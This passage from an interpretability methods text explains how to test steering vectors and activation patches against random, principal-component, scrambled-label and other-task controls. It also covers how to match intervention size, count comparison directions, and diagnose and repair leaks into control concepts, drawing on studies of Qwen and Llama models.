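| Random | Draw random numbers and set the length | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
| Leading principal components | Randomly combine the few directions along which activations vary most | Any direction with large natural variation has the effect |
| Another task | Apply the same method to examples of another task or concept | General content shared by many tasks has the effect |
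| Scrambled labels | Apply the same method to the same examples with randomly assigned labels | The examples and the fitting method have the effect without the concept |

Control labels keep the division into masculine and feminine but change the output words, while scrambled labels keep the output words but destroy the division. The order in the table is only a guide, because a vector for a closely related task can be harder to beat than a scrambled one. The competing-target test, described earlier, uses a rival concept for this reason.

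### Why random directions are easy to beat

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) used a random control in the usual way. Adding a direction for English versus Chinese to the activations of a small Qwen model made 99.4% of the characters in its output Chinese. A random vector of the same length gave 2.7%, so not just any vector of that length makes the model switch to Chinese.

A direction can score far higher than a random one and still be imprecise. In the idealised model with one axis per concept, a direction's score is the square of its cosine with the concept's axis. For a random direction in GPT-J, that cosine is typically about 1/64, so the score is about 1/4,096. A direction 80 degrees away from the concept's axis has a cosine of 0.17, so it scores about 3%, more than a hundred times as much as the random direction.

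*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compared concept directions with random ones in 29 models. Deleting a concept direction reduced the separation between activations for sentences with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, while deleting a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. In each of the 472 combinations of model and concept, deleting the concept direction had a larger effect than deleting any of the ten random directions. The average effect was over 900 times larger for concept directions, but Henry points out that the random figure is the chance level, which is one over the number of dimensions. The ratio therefore grows with the width of the model even if the concept direction gets no better, so on its own it mostly reflects the size of the activation space.

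### Three families of comparison directions in one experiment

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran three of these comparisons on one vector, which was meant to make Qwen3-14B stick to the truth instead of agreeing with a mistaken user. They built it by contrastive activation addition, which uses the average difference between the activations for paired examples as the vector. On 128 questions, the vector raised the model's preference for the intended answer, measured as the difference between the model's raw scores for two answers, by 4.23 on average.

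They then built 320 random directions, 320 random combinations of the top eight principal components, and 320 directions from scrambled labels. To scramble the labels, they reversed each pair's difference with probability one half before averaging. They adjusted the strength of every direction, including the original, so that each changed the output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

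| Comparison family | 95th percentile of the effect | Directions that beat the original | Corrected p-value | Cosine with the original of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of 1% in advance. The vector passed against random and principal-component directions but failed against scrambled ones. It also failed a stricter requirement, concerning the questions where steering helped least, against all three kinds of direction. To check that the whole test could be passed, they later ran it on vectors for continuing English text in French, which passed in both Qwen3-14B and a DeepSeek model.

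The random directions had a surprisingly large average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the original vector's 4.23, so almost any disturbance of this strength can produce some of that effect. A researcher who assumed that random directions do nothing would have credited all 4.23 to the concept.

In the other results, the size of an effect revealed little about the exact direction. Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 directions by their cosine with the original. Those near 0.30 achieved 73% of the original's effect on average, although they were more than 70 degrees away from it. Those near 0.49 achieved 85%, and those near 0.90 achieved 97%. They did this analysis after seeing the results, and the groups mix three families that differ in other ways too. Still, many quite different directions would have looked successful on this behavior. As expected, reversing the original vector also reversed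 the sign of its effect, to −3.90.

### How scrambled directions stay aligned with the original

All four scrambled directions that beat the original were close copies of it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, even though they came from random labels. Luo and colleagues explain this with a short calculation.

Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i, let n be the number of pairs, and let u be the direction of the average difference, which is the direction under test. A scrambled vector is the average of the same differences with random signs. Its component along u typically has the size

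rms(dᵢ·u) / √n

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The length of the whole scrambled vector is about rms(|dᵢ|) / √n. The researcher then rescales the vector, so only the ratio of the two matters, and √n cancels. The typical cosine between a scrambled direction and the original is therefore approximately

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

Suppose every difference extends 3 units along u and 4 units in a perpendicular direction that varies from pair to pair. Each difference then has length 5, and A is 3/5 = 0.6. In the experiment, A was 0.606 and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.577. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the component along u and the total length shrink at the same rate.

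This creates a problem for good minimal pairs. If the pairs differ only in gender and the model represents gender in the same way every time, all the differences are parallel and A is 1. A scrambled direction is then either the original or its exact reverse. About half of the scrambled directions would score as well as the original, so a good gender direction would fail the comparison. Luo and colleagues simulated scrambling on 21 combinations of model, layer and example set, all with models from two related Qwen series. The spread of the cosines ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

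Luo and colleagues don't conclude that the comparison is invalid. If swapping the labels within a pair is a fair model of having no concept, the p-value still measures how often random labels would give an effect this large. But the concept may still be relevant even if its direction does worse than scrambled directions with a high A, because the scrambled directions may contain the concept. They therefore recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines alongside the result. Both can be computed from the stored activations.

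A researcher can also reduce the overlap by reversing exactly half of the pairs, as Luo and colleagues did in their tests of the French vectors, with eight reversals in every block of 16. If every pair has the same component along u, the components of the reversed and unreversed pairs cancel, and the scrambled direction has no component along u. But the real labels are then no longer one of the possible draws, so the share of draws that beat the original is no longer an exact p-value.

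### An effect that scrambled labels mostly reproduced

Eftekharizadeh found a case where the choice of comparison changed the conclusion. He studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a claim that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the models then had to explain their choices, they rarely attributed them to the expert.

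Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that recovered which option the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions accounted for about 95% of the variation between matched activations on held-out questions. He deleted the component along the relevant direction at the last token of the question and measured the effect on the first word of the explanation. He scaled the effect so that 1 equals the change from having the expert name a different option.

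The effect was 0.0028, with a 95% interval from 0.0022 to 0.0035. With all three random seeds, it was clearly larger than the effect of a random direction drawn to match the natural variation of the activations. By that comparison, the explanation appeared to depend on the cue. Eftekharizadeh then shuffled the option letters separately for every training question and refitted the directions with the same procedure. These directions reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The result therefore failed a criterion set in advance, which required the upper end of the 95% interval for this share to be below 50%.

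The original effect was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself, so a small artifact could easily account for most of it. It would be more surprising for an artifact to account for the same share of the effect if the patch had a success rate of 0.8. Scrambling also changed which options the fitting procedure compared, so the real and scrambled fits differed in more than the meaning of the labels. Luo and colleagues' analysis suggests also measuring the cosines between the real and scrambled directions, which would show how much information about the cue survived the scrambling.

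When a patch replaces entire components, there is no direction to swap, but the researcher can apply the same approach by changing the source. Eftekharizadeh copied component activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. The effect was 0.194 when the source contained the same cue and 0.189 when it contained a different one. Nearly all of the effect therefore occurred whichever option the expert had named, so the first figure alone is not enough to show that the patch transferred the cue.

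### How often steering vectors pass

These two failures don't show that most concept directions fail. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested 109 steering settings across four models and seven behaviors, such as refusing requests or agreeing with the user. Like Luo and colleagues, Raj built the vectors by contrastive activation addition. The study compared the real vector in each setting with 20 directions from each of three families and counted how often it exceeded the family's 97.5th percentile.

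| Model | Settings | Random, equal length | Random, equal effect on unrelated text | Scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 91% | 84% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 100% | 83% | 79% |

Across the four models, 105 of the 109 vectors beat random directions of equal length, 92 beat random directions with an equal effect on unrelated text, and 79 beat scrambled directions. Raj concludes that the effects depend on the learned directions. The scrambled comparison was still the hardest overall, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, and almost half of the vectors in Llama 3.1 failed it.

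Raj also reports that the scrambled directions had an average effect close to zero in every model, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors. But scrambled directions are as likely to point against the original as along it, so their effects tend to cancel in the average even if individual draws work almost as well as the real vector. The relevant comparison is therefore with the upper end of the distribution. With only 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile is close to the highest value, and Raj treats these shares as descriptive rather than as significance tests.

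### Vectors built for another task

Comparing with a vector for another task can reveal general content that none of the random controls detect. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrated it. They then added a function vector, built by averaging the output of selected attention heads over prompts with the correct answers. They scored the effect on a scale where 1 means that the vector improved the model's preference for the right answer as much as copying in the activations from the correct prompt at all later layers. They gave every comparison vector the same length as the function vector.

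| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Right task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Another task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Average natural change, from other prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.18 | −0.32 |

Only the right vector worked in Llama, but in Qwen the vector for another task worked at least as well as the right one. The 95% intervals in Qwen overlap (0.38 to 0.72 for the right task and 0.51 to 0.84 for the other), so the wrong vector wasn't clearly better, but there is no sign that the effect depends on using the vector for the right task. Comparing only with a random vector would not have revealed this, because the right vector scored three times as high as the random one.

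Shih and colleagues tested one task per model, on 64 prompts each, and chose settings where steering was strong, so the results don't establish a general difference between Qwen and Llama. They do show that a researcher can't infer specificity from how a vector was built, since the method was the same in both models. Qwen's result may arise because both vectors carry a general signal to follow the pattern in the examples. For a gender direction, the equivalent comparison would be to fit a direction to number or tense by the same method and test it on the gender pairs.

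### Matching the size of the intervention

The function vector in that experiment was also 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened it to the length of that difference, its effect fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. Comparing the full-length vector with a random vector of the shorter length would have shown a large advantage, most of it due to length. The comparison is fair only if both interventions have the same size, and there are two common ways to measure size.

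Matching by norm makes both edits move the activation the same distance. It is simple and needs no extra runs. But the model may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others, so edits with the same norm can disrupt it to very different degrees.

Matching by effect on unrelated text corrects for this. The researcher measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs with and without the edit, on prompts that have nothing to do with the target. For a small edit of strength c along direction v, Luo and colleagues give the approximation

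divergence ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. The divergence grows with the square of the strength, while the effect on the target grows in proportion to it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a gender vector raises the gender score by 2 and a random vector of the same length raises it by 1. If the gender vector also causes four times as much divergence on unrelated text, the researcher has to halve its strength to make the divergences equal. Its effect on the gender score then falls to 1, the same as the random vector's.

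This makes the second method better suited to a direction that may be too broad. Such a direction tends to change unrelated text, and matching by norm ignores that cost. Matching by divergence forces the researcher to weaken the broad direction until it disturbs unrelated text no more than its competitors do. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose prompts unrelated to the target and keep them separate from the test data. Raj used 48 prompts taken from the other six behaviors.
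2. Apply the tested direction and measure the average divergence on these prompts.
3. For each comparison direction, adjust the strength until it causes the same divergence. Raj accepted a difference of up to 10%, and Luo and colleagues required every direction to fall between 0.09 and 0.11.
4. Fix the strengths, and only then measure the effect on the target.

Some directions can't be matched. Raj matched 95% of the random directions overall but only 82% in Mistral. The match also holds only for the chosen prompts, so a direction that disturbs the model on other kinds of text can still have an unfair advantage.

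A patch is harder to match in size than a steering vector because it has no strength setting. Its size is |(s − b)·d|, where s and b are the source and base activations and d is the direction, scaled to length one. Suppose the two activations are 10 units apart in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A patch along the line between them moves the base by 10 units, while a patch along a random direction typically moves it by about 0.16, even though both directions have length one.

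The researcher can leave the random patch at 0.16, which tests whether copying information along a random direction works. It almost never does, so the result is nearly certain in advance. Alternatively, the researcher can add a random vector 10 units long, which tests whether any disturbance as large as the real patch has the same effect. This comparison is more informative, but the edit is no longer a patch and may produce an activation that the model would never have on a real input.

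Deleting along a principal-component or scrambled direction can remove more or less than deleting along the real one, so Eftekharizadeh recommends measuring the size of each edit. In Llama-3.2-3B, deleting along scrambled directions removed 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as deleting along the real direction, so unequal size doesn't explain why the scrambled directions did so well. Deleting along random directions matched to the activations' natural variation removed about 1.9 times as much as deleting along the real direction but had a smaller effect.

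His only positive result came from a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, where replacing the component along the cue direction passed all his criteria. But the measurement showed that the real edits were about three times as large as the scrambled ones and about twelve times as large as the random ones, so the cue direction may have outperformed the controls only because it moved the activation further. He reported the pass with this alternative explanation and left the criteria unchanged.

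### How many comparison directions to run

The number of comparison directions limits how strong the evidence can be. If k of B comparison directions do at least as well as the original, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 directions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 5%. Luo and colleagues first planned to use 100 directions per family. After correction for three families, the lowest possible p-value would have been 3/101, or about 3%, so no vector could have met their 1% threshold. They needed about 300 directions per family and used 320.

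Random directions need no fitting, so a researcher can easily run hundreds. Scrambled class means take only slightly more computation because they reuse the same activations. Distributed alignment search takes more because every scrambled direction requires a new search. With only a few scrambled searches, the researcher can't calculate a useful p-value but can report the share of the original effect that the scrambled directions reproduce, with an interval, as Eftekharizadeh did.

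The share of a concept direction's effect that control directions achieve is worth reporting even when there are enough controls for a p-value. Luo and colleagues' vector had a larger effect than 316 of 320 scrambled directions, but the scrambled direction at the 95th percentile achieved 97% of the vector's effect.

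## Reading a failed control and narrowing the direction

Patching along a gender direction can change grammatical number even when that direction beats every comparison direction. Several different faults can cause this, and the repair for one may not fix another. The patched model's answers to the failed control questions often narrow down the cause, so the researcher should read them before refitting the direction.

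| Explanation | Sign | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| The subspace has too many dimensions | A smaller subspace leaks much less and works almost as well on the target | Refit with fewer dimensions |
| The fitting pairs differed in more than the target | The leak shrinks or disappears after refitting on balanced pairs | Rebuild the pairs |
| Meaning links the two concepts | The control answer changes to whatever the new target value implies | Replace the control |
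| The model stores the two concepts together | The leak persists across fitting methods, pairs and layers | Rename the claim |
| The patch damages the output in general | Many answers match neither the base nor the source | Try another layer |

### Reading the patched answers

General damage is easy to mistake for partial success. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B a passage and a table that assigned a letter to each of four languages, then asked for the letter of the passage's language. The patch came from a source prompt with a different language and table. Suppose the base passage is in Japanese, the source passage is in Swedish, and the base table lists K for Japanese and V for Swedish. A patch that transfers only the language should change the answer from K to V.

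If the patch damages the model so much that it only guesses, it still picks V a quarter of the time, while the unpatched model almost never does. In one of Mazaheri's runs, comparing these two rates made damage look like transfer and produced six false positives. Mazaheri therefore subtracts the average rate of the two remaining letters from the rate of V, and also reports how often the model still gives the base's answer.

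At layer 36 of 64, the difference was 0.07 to 0.11, and the model still gave the base's answer 81% of the time. From layer 48 on, the difference rose to between 0.14 and 0.32, but the model gave the base's answer only about 20% of the time. With a difference of 0.25 and 19% base answers, the model would be choosing each of the two irrelevant letters about 19% of the time, as often as the base's answer. Mazaheri doesn't count these later layers as evidence that the patch transferred the language.

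When two concepts are related in meaning, a patch to the target may change the control because the model infers the control value from the new target value. If a patch moves Paris to Japan, for example, "Asia" is the right answer to a question about its continent. The patch may also have copied the control value directly from the source. To tell these apart, the researcher can choose a source whose control value differs from the one its target value suggests. Montreal's main language is French, but most people in Canada speak English. If a country patch from Montreal into Tokyo changes the answer about language to "English", the model probably inferred the language from the country. If the answer changes to "French", the patch probably carried over Montreal's language.

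Badly matched fitting pairs are a common cause of leaks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age direction that also carries gender because it was computed mostly from examples of old men. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) makes the same point about topic, writing style and length.

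The imbalance determines the size of the leak. In an invented example, gender and tense have separate axes, and 80% of the feminine sentences but 20% of the masculine ones are in the past tense. The difference between the class means is then (1, 0.6), whereas it would be (1, 0) if tense were balanced. In the idealised model described earlier, this direction scores 1/1.36, or about 0.74, on gender and 0.36/1.36, or about 0.26, on tense.

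*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes an extreme case. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to decide whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. It answered "entailment" every time, so it got all 4,957 contradictions wrong. Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations on examples it got right and examples it got wrong. Because the model was right only when the correct label was "entailment", the vector captured the label.

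Adding the vector only on problems whose answer was "contradiction" raised accuracy to 100% with no side effects. Adding it on entailment problems that the model already solved lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% and produced 298 false "contradiction" answers. When nearly all the errors are the same word, this suggests that the direction represents that word. Using the first principal component instead of the difference of means gave almost the same result, 44.2%, so changing the fitting method didn't remove the problem.

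### Entangled attributes in Llama2-7B

The RAVEL results on cities include leaks with different causes. With ordinary distributed alignment search, continent leaked into timezone in 62% of patches. Huang and colleagues point out that most timezone names begin with the continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so a patch that makes the model output "Asia" can also change the timezone answer. Some of their prompts ask for the timezone as an offset, such as "UTC+5:30", and scoring those separately would show how much of the leak comes from the names.

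Adding the control questions to the training objective produced a continent feature that changed the timezone much less often. The two attributes can therefore largely be separated in the model, and the first direction was a poor one.

Huang and colleagues tested five supervised methods: an adversarial probe, two ways of selecting individual neurons and both versions of distributed alignment search. Country and language stayed entangled under all five, as did latitude and longitude, meaning that patches aimed at one attribute in a pair also changed the other. Language and continent, however, could be separated.

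One explanation is that the model itself stores country and language together. Huang and colleagues lean towards this view because methods with different training objectives failed on the same pairs, and they call the side effects "seemingly unavoidable". A result from a second model, Llama3-8B, gives some support. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to choose the tokens and the subspace for each patch, and the network chose very similar subspaces for latitude and longitude.

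The other reading is that all five methods missed a better direction. All five patch either a linear subspace or a set of neurons, and only at the last token of the city's name. If the model separates country from language at another token or in a non-linear code, all five would fail.

Sun and colleagues show that a better search can reduce a leak that seemed to come from the model. On cities, multi-task distributed alignment search had a Cause score of 55.8% and an Iso score of 77.9%. Their own method raised these to 70.8% and 93.9%, so the earlier search caused part of the leak. Their method selected more than one token in 53% of cases, which suggests that the restriction to one token mattered.

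Checking whether the leak runs both ways gives further evidence about why a control failed. If the model computes a city's language from its country, a country patch should change the language, but a language patch needn't change the country. Ordinary distributed alignment search can't show this difference reliably. A search scored only on language may find the country subspace, because copying the country usually produces the right language too. The comparison is more reliable if the search also penalises changes to the country.

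### Reducing the number of dimensions

For a subspace of tens or hundreds of dimensions, shrinking it is the natural first repair, because a smaller subspace has less room for other concepts. The way researchers choose the size can make the subspace too broad. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions out of 4,096 and kept the size with the highest average of Cause and Iso. For most attributes, the two versions of distributed alignment search did best with a large subspace, such as 512 or 2,048 dimensions. Because a gain in Cause can offset a loss in Iso, choosing by the average may select a subspace that fails the controls.

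The procedure is as follows:

1. Fit a separate subspace at each of several sizes, for example 1, 8, 64 and 512 dimensions.
2. Measure Cause and Iso for each on data that the search didn't use.
3. Plot Cause against Iso, with one point for each size.
4. Take the smallest subspace that reaches the minimum Cause fixed in advance, and check every control separately.

Suppose Cause is 0.70, 0.78 and 0.84 at 8, 64 and 512 dimensions, while Iso is 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. Going from 64 to 512 dimensions raises Cause by 6 points and lowers Iso by 29, so most of the extra dimensions carry something other than the target. If Iso stays low even at one dimension, the number of dimensions isn't the reason.

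The researcher has to refit the subspace at each size because the dimensions found by distributed alignment search have no natural order. Rotating the basis vectors within the subspace leaves the patch unchanged, so dropping the last half of them would remove an arbitrary half of the subspace.

The main drawback is that each subspace size requires its own search. Huang and colleagues report that searching for a 128-dimensional subspace in Llama2-7B takes about 50 seconds per 1,000 training examples. A smaller subspace may also transfer the target less completely, but it doesn't have to be very small to be selective. Their multi-task version achieved high scores with about 4% of the dimensions, or roughly 160.

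### Rebuilding the pairs

If the pairs used to fit the direction caused the failure, the researcher has to make the other concepts vary independently of the target. In the gender example, half of the feminine sentences and half of the masculine ones should be in the past tense. The difference between the class means then has no tense component, and the direction's score on tense falls from 0.26 to 0.

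If a method searches for a high patching score, the pairs also need expected answers that distinguish the concept from its controls. The multiple-choice data of Mueller and colleagues are a useful model. Some of their source prompts move the correct option to another position, some change the letters, and some do both. When both change, patching the position should give a different answer from patching the letter, so patching a subspace that carries both can't produce both expected answers.

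Most of the effort goes into writing examples. Crossing a two-valued target with five two-valued controls gives 64 combinations, and some may be hard to express naturally. Assigning the control values at random avoids writing every combination but leaves chance imbalances in a small dataset. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* warns that imbalances can remain even after deliberate balancing, because people can only balance the features they have thought of.

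Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing successes and failures within each label, but this is impossible if the model fails on every example of a label, such as contradiction. They also suggest building examples with the labels swapped, or removing the output words' directions from the vector.

Balanced pairs don't help when the model represents the concept differently in different contexts. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from correlation. One of its concepts is grammatical number, both in simple subjects, such as "The grandfather", and in subjects with a relative clause, such as "The grandfather that the father visits". A single direction fitted to both kinds of subject may not match how the model represents number in either, and may partly capture the difference between the two kinds.

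Their method, CARE, fits one shared direction w₀ and a further direction w_z for each context z, which it keeps at right angles to w₀. Both have length one. The score for an activation h is

w₀·h + w_z·h + a constant

and a standard function converts it to the probability that the concept is present. CARE trains all the directions together and can add a penalty if the shared direction predicts much better in some contexts than in others. When the relation between context and concept changed after training, CARE identified the concepts more accurately than single-direction methods and still worked for interventions.

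After a control fails, a researcher can use this method to compare contexts. If the shared direction passes the controls and still transfers the target concept, it can replace the original direction. If the transfer also requires the extra directions, the concept has no single direction across these contexts. The method requires a context label for every training example, and the researcher has to decide which contexts to distinguish.

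### Training on the target and the controls together

Multi-task distributed alignment search adds the control questions to the search itself. For each pair of source and base entities, Huang and colleagues patch the same subspace into prompts about the target and prompts about the n controls. With CE for cross-entropy, the loss is

loss = CE(target answer, source's value) + (1/n) × sum over controls of CE(control answer, base's value)

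Cross-entropy here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the patched model gives the expected answer. If the model gives the source's continent a probability of 0.5, and the base's country and language probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + (0.11 + 0.22)/2, or about 0.86. A patch that did nothing would leave the controls intact, but if the source's continent had a probability of 0.01, the first term alone would be 4.6.

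The table gives the scores of both versions on new cities in Llama2-7B, in percent.

| Target | Cause, ordinary search | Iso, ordinary search | Cause, multi-task | Iso, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
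| Timezone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

Multi-task training raised Iso by 22 to 53 points and lowered Cause by 11 to 22. Two attributes can still be entangled when the average Iso is high. With an Iso of 91.4% over five controls, latitude patches could change the longitude up to 43% of the time if they left the other four controls unchanged. By the same calculation, country patches could change the language up to 87% of the time.

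On some targets, the search increased selectivity by weakening the effect on the concept itself. For the past tense of new verbs, Cause fell from 92.0% to 1.2%. For language on new prompts, Iso rose from 27.7% to 90.3%, but Cause fell from 54.0% to 20.0%.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined such a failure in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers ran a multi-task search for the language of a city and sampled target questions five times as often as control questions to favour transfer, but patches still gave the predicted answer on only 14.3% of held-out pairs.

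Li and colleagues then patched every city into every other and grouped the cities for which patches worked in both directions. Nearly all patches worked within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones, but patches between languages mostly failed. Within one language, a patch should leave the answer unchanged, so even a patch with no effect would succeed. Li and colleagues conclude that the search isolated the feature only by "collapsing the target representation itself".

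Multi-task search nearly lost the target on verbs in Llama2-7B, but it did better on verbs in Llama3-8B, where Sun and colleagues report a Cause of 74.3% and an Iso of 79.6%. The Llama2-7B result therefore doesn't show that the method always fails on entangled concepts. The model and layer both differed, so either may explain the improvement.

The researcher needs prompts and known answers for every control used in training, and more computing resources. Sun and colleagues report that multi-task search needs 4.1 GB of memory per attribute on top of 16 GB for the model. Training on all 23 RAVEL attributes at once would take about 110 GB.

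### Removing the control directions

A researcher can also edit the direction without running another search for the target:

1. Fit a direction to each failed control.
2. Convert these directions into a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace, and write them as the columns of a matrix U.
3. Compute d′ = d − UUᵀd, which removes everything that d shares with the control directions, and rescale d′ to length one.
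4. Repeat the target test and all the control tests with d′.

The second step matters because control directions usually overlap, and subtracting them one at a time would leave part of the overlap behind. If d′ still transfers the target and the leak is gone, the repair worked. If the target effect disappears too, the original success depended on what the concepts share, as with the ethical-framework vectors described earlier, which depended on a general request to apply a framework.

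In Mazaheri's language experiment, for example, the effect remained after this step. Each of 20 languages had its own direction, calculated from layer 39's average influence on the output word for that language. The average cosine between two directions was 0.50, so deleting the Swedish direction also deleted much of what lay along the Japanese one. The apparent effect of Swedish could therefore have come from a general representation of language.

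If every pair of the 20 directions had a cosine of exactly 0.50, removing the other 19 would leave each direction with about 72% of its length, a substantial loss that still leaves plenty to test. Mazaheri patched the whole activation from the source, then deleted one direction from it and measured how much less often the model gave the predicted letter. The ranges cover three ways of pairing sources with bases.

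| Deleted from the patched activation | Fall in the rate of the predicted letter |
|---|---|
| Direction for the source's language | 0.113 to 0.193 |
| The same direction after removing the other 19 | 0.127 to 0.213 |
| Random direction, scaled to remove the same amount | −0.013 to 0.007 |
| Directions for other languages, average | −0.017 to 0.015 |

The effect was as large after orthogonalisation as before, so it didn't depend on what the language directions have in common. More than half of the original patch's effect remained after the deletion, so other parts of the activation also carried the language.

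Changing an activation along a concept direction can still affect a control concept after the two directions have been made orthogonal. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that two directions can be at right angles while the activation's values along them are statistically dependent. On a unit sphere, for example, a point whose first coordinate is near 1 must have a second coordinate near 0.

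The choice of control direction also matters. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the gender direction d = (1, 0) is already perpendicular to the tense difference (0, 1), so removing that difference from d leaves d unchanged, and a gender patch along d still changes the tense.

The model in that example computes tense from half the first coordinate plus the second, so the researcher has to remove the tense readout (0.5, 1) from d instead. This changes d to (0.89, −0.45), and moving along it no longer affects tense. However, the repair lowers the success rate on gender from 1 to 0.8 when the source also differs from the base in tense. In a real model, the readout isn't known exactly, but the researcher can estimate it from the gradient of the control answer.

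Another option is to push the directions apart while fitting them, as *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) does by adding a penalty for every pair of concept directions that isn't perpendicular. Too large a penalty will probably produce perpendicular directions that no longer track their concepts, so the target direction has to pass its own test again after either kind of repair.

### Trying another layer

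Two concepts that overlap at one layer may be separate at another. In Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues could transfer a city's country fairly well from layer 8 onward, but patches at layer 8 also changed many other attributes. The Iso score for country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, which also had the best overall score. Sun and colleagues found the best separation in Llama3-8B at a similar depth, around layer 15.

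Moving to a later layer helps only up to a point. In Yuan and Vlachos's experiment, the late-layer vector carried the answer label, and in Mazaheri's, patches beyond the middle layers replaced or damaged much of the computation. A researcher should therefore expect the best layer to be somewhere in the middle and check the control answers for signs of both problems.

Each layer requires new activations and usually a new search, so trying four subspace sizes at each of 16 layers takes 64 searches. Li and colleagues reduced the number of searches by testing widely spaced layers first and then the layers around the best ones. A pass at layer 16 doesn't cancel a failure at layer 8, so the researcher should report both results and limit the claim to layer 16.

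### Holding out controls

Controls that guided any of these repairs no longer count as a test. Multi-task search minimises its error on the listed controls, so a good Iso score on them is expected, just as a good Cause score is expected on the training pairs. A control also stops being a test if the researcher removes its direction by hand, or tries ten layers and keeps the one where it passes.

Sun and colleagues hid the part of the base prompt that revealed the question, because their network could otherwise have satisfied the controls without finding a subspace for the attribute. The network takes the name of the target attribute as input and also has access to the base prompt. With the question included, it could patch a token that affected the answer when the question was about the target, and patch nothing when the question was about a control. This would give high Cause and Iso scores.

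Testing on new entities and prompts isn't enough without new control attributes. RAVEL tests multi-task search on cities that the search hasn't used, but the controls are the same five attributes it trained on. A good score shows that the separation extends to new cities, but not that patching the continent feature leaves the model's answers about a city's population or climate unchanged.

The researcher should divide the controls before the first search, use some for fitting and repair, and patch the others only once, at the end. The held-out controls should include a near control that isn't nearly identical to a training control. For example, if the search was already fitted to leave latitude unchanged, longitude is an easy test because the model's representations of the two overlap. With only a few controls, the researcher can hold out each in turn, which requires one search per control.

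The examples need a similar division. Mazaheri chose layer 39 using 20 passages and one of its attention heads using 25. Mazaheri later compared the 25 distinct passages used for these choices with 55 others. The patch's effect was 0.400 on the first group and 0.364 on the second, so the effect didn't come from a lucky choice of layer. Mueller and colleagues go further by keeping one of their benchmark's test sets private, so researchers can't adjust their methods to it.

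If a held-out control fails, the researcher can use it to repair the direction again, but it then becomes a training control. The next final test needs a new held-out control.

### Keeping the direction and changing the claim

Keeping the direction but describing it more accurately is reasonable when the patch clearly affects the target, the leak goes to a few identifiable concepts, and the leak persists with fewer dimensions, balanced pairs, multi-task training and other layers. It isn't reasonable when the patch causes general damage, because the patch then has no consistent content to describe.

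If patching a country direction in Llama2-7B also changes the language, the researcher could relabel it as a direction for "country and language at layer 16, at the last token of a city's name". Language can then no longer serve as a control, because it is part of the target. The researcher should also test the new claim on new cities, where a patch should change both country and language to the source's values and leave other attributes unchanged.

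A direction that fails a control may need a narrower name. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C", where each letter is a true-or-false condition. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that seemed to encode the final answer, with a patching accuracy of about 78%. When they grouped the inputs by which patches worked, one group consisted mainly of cases where "A and B" was false. In those cases the final answer equals C, so a direction that encoded only C could appear to encode the answer. They replaced the single concept with two, C and "A and B", and found separate locations for them.

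This kind of grouping requires many patches: with 512 inputs, patching every input into every other takes 261,632 runs. A first step that takes less compute is to split the existing results by the values of the target and the controls and see where the failures are concentrated.

The vector in Yuan and Vlachos's experiment made the model answer "contradiction" whether or not there was one. It is a real direction with a reliable effect, but it encodes an output label, which is a much more modest description than the original one. It would be wrong to say that the vector repairs the model's reasoning.

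## What passing the controls does not show

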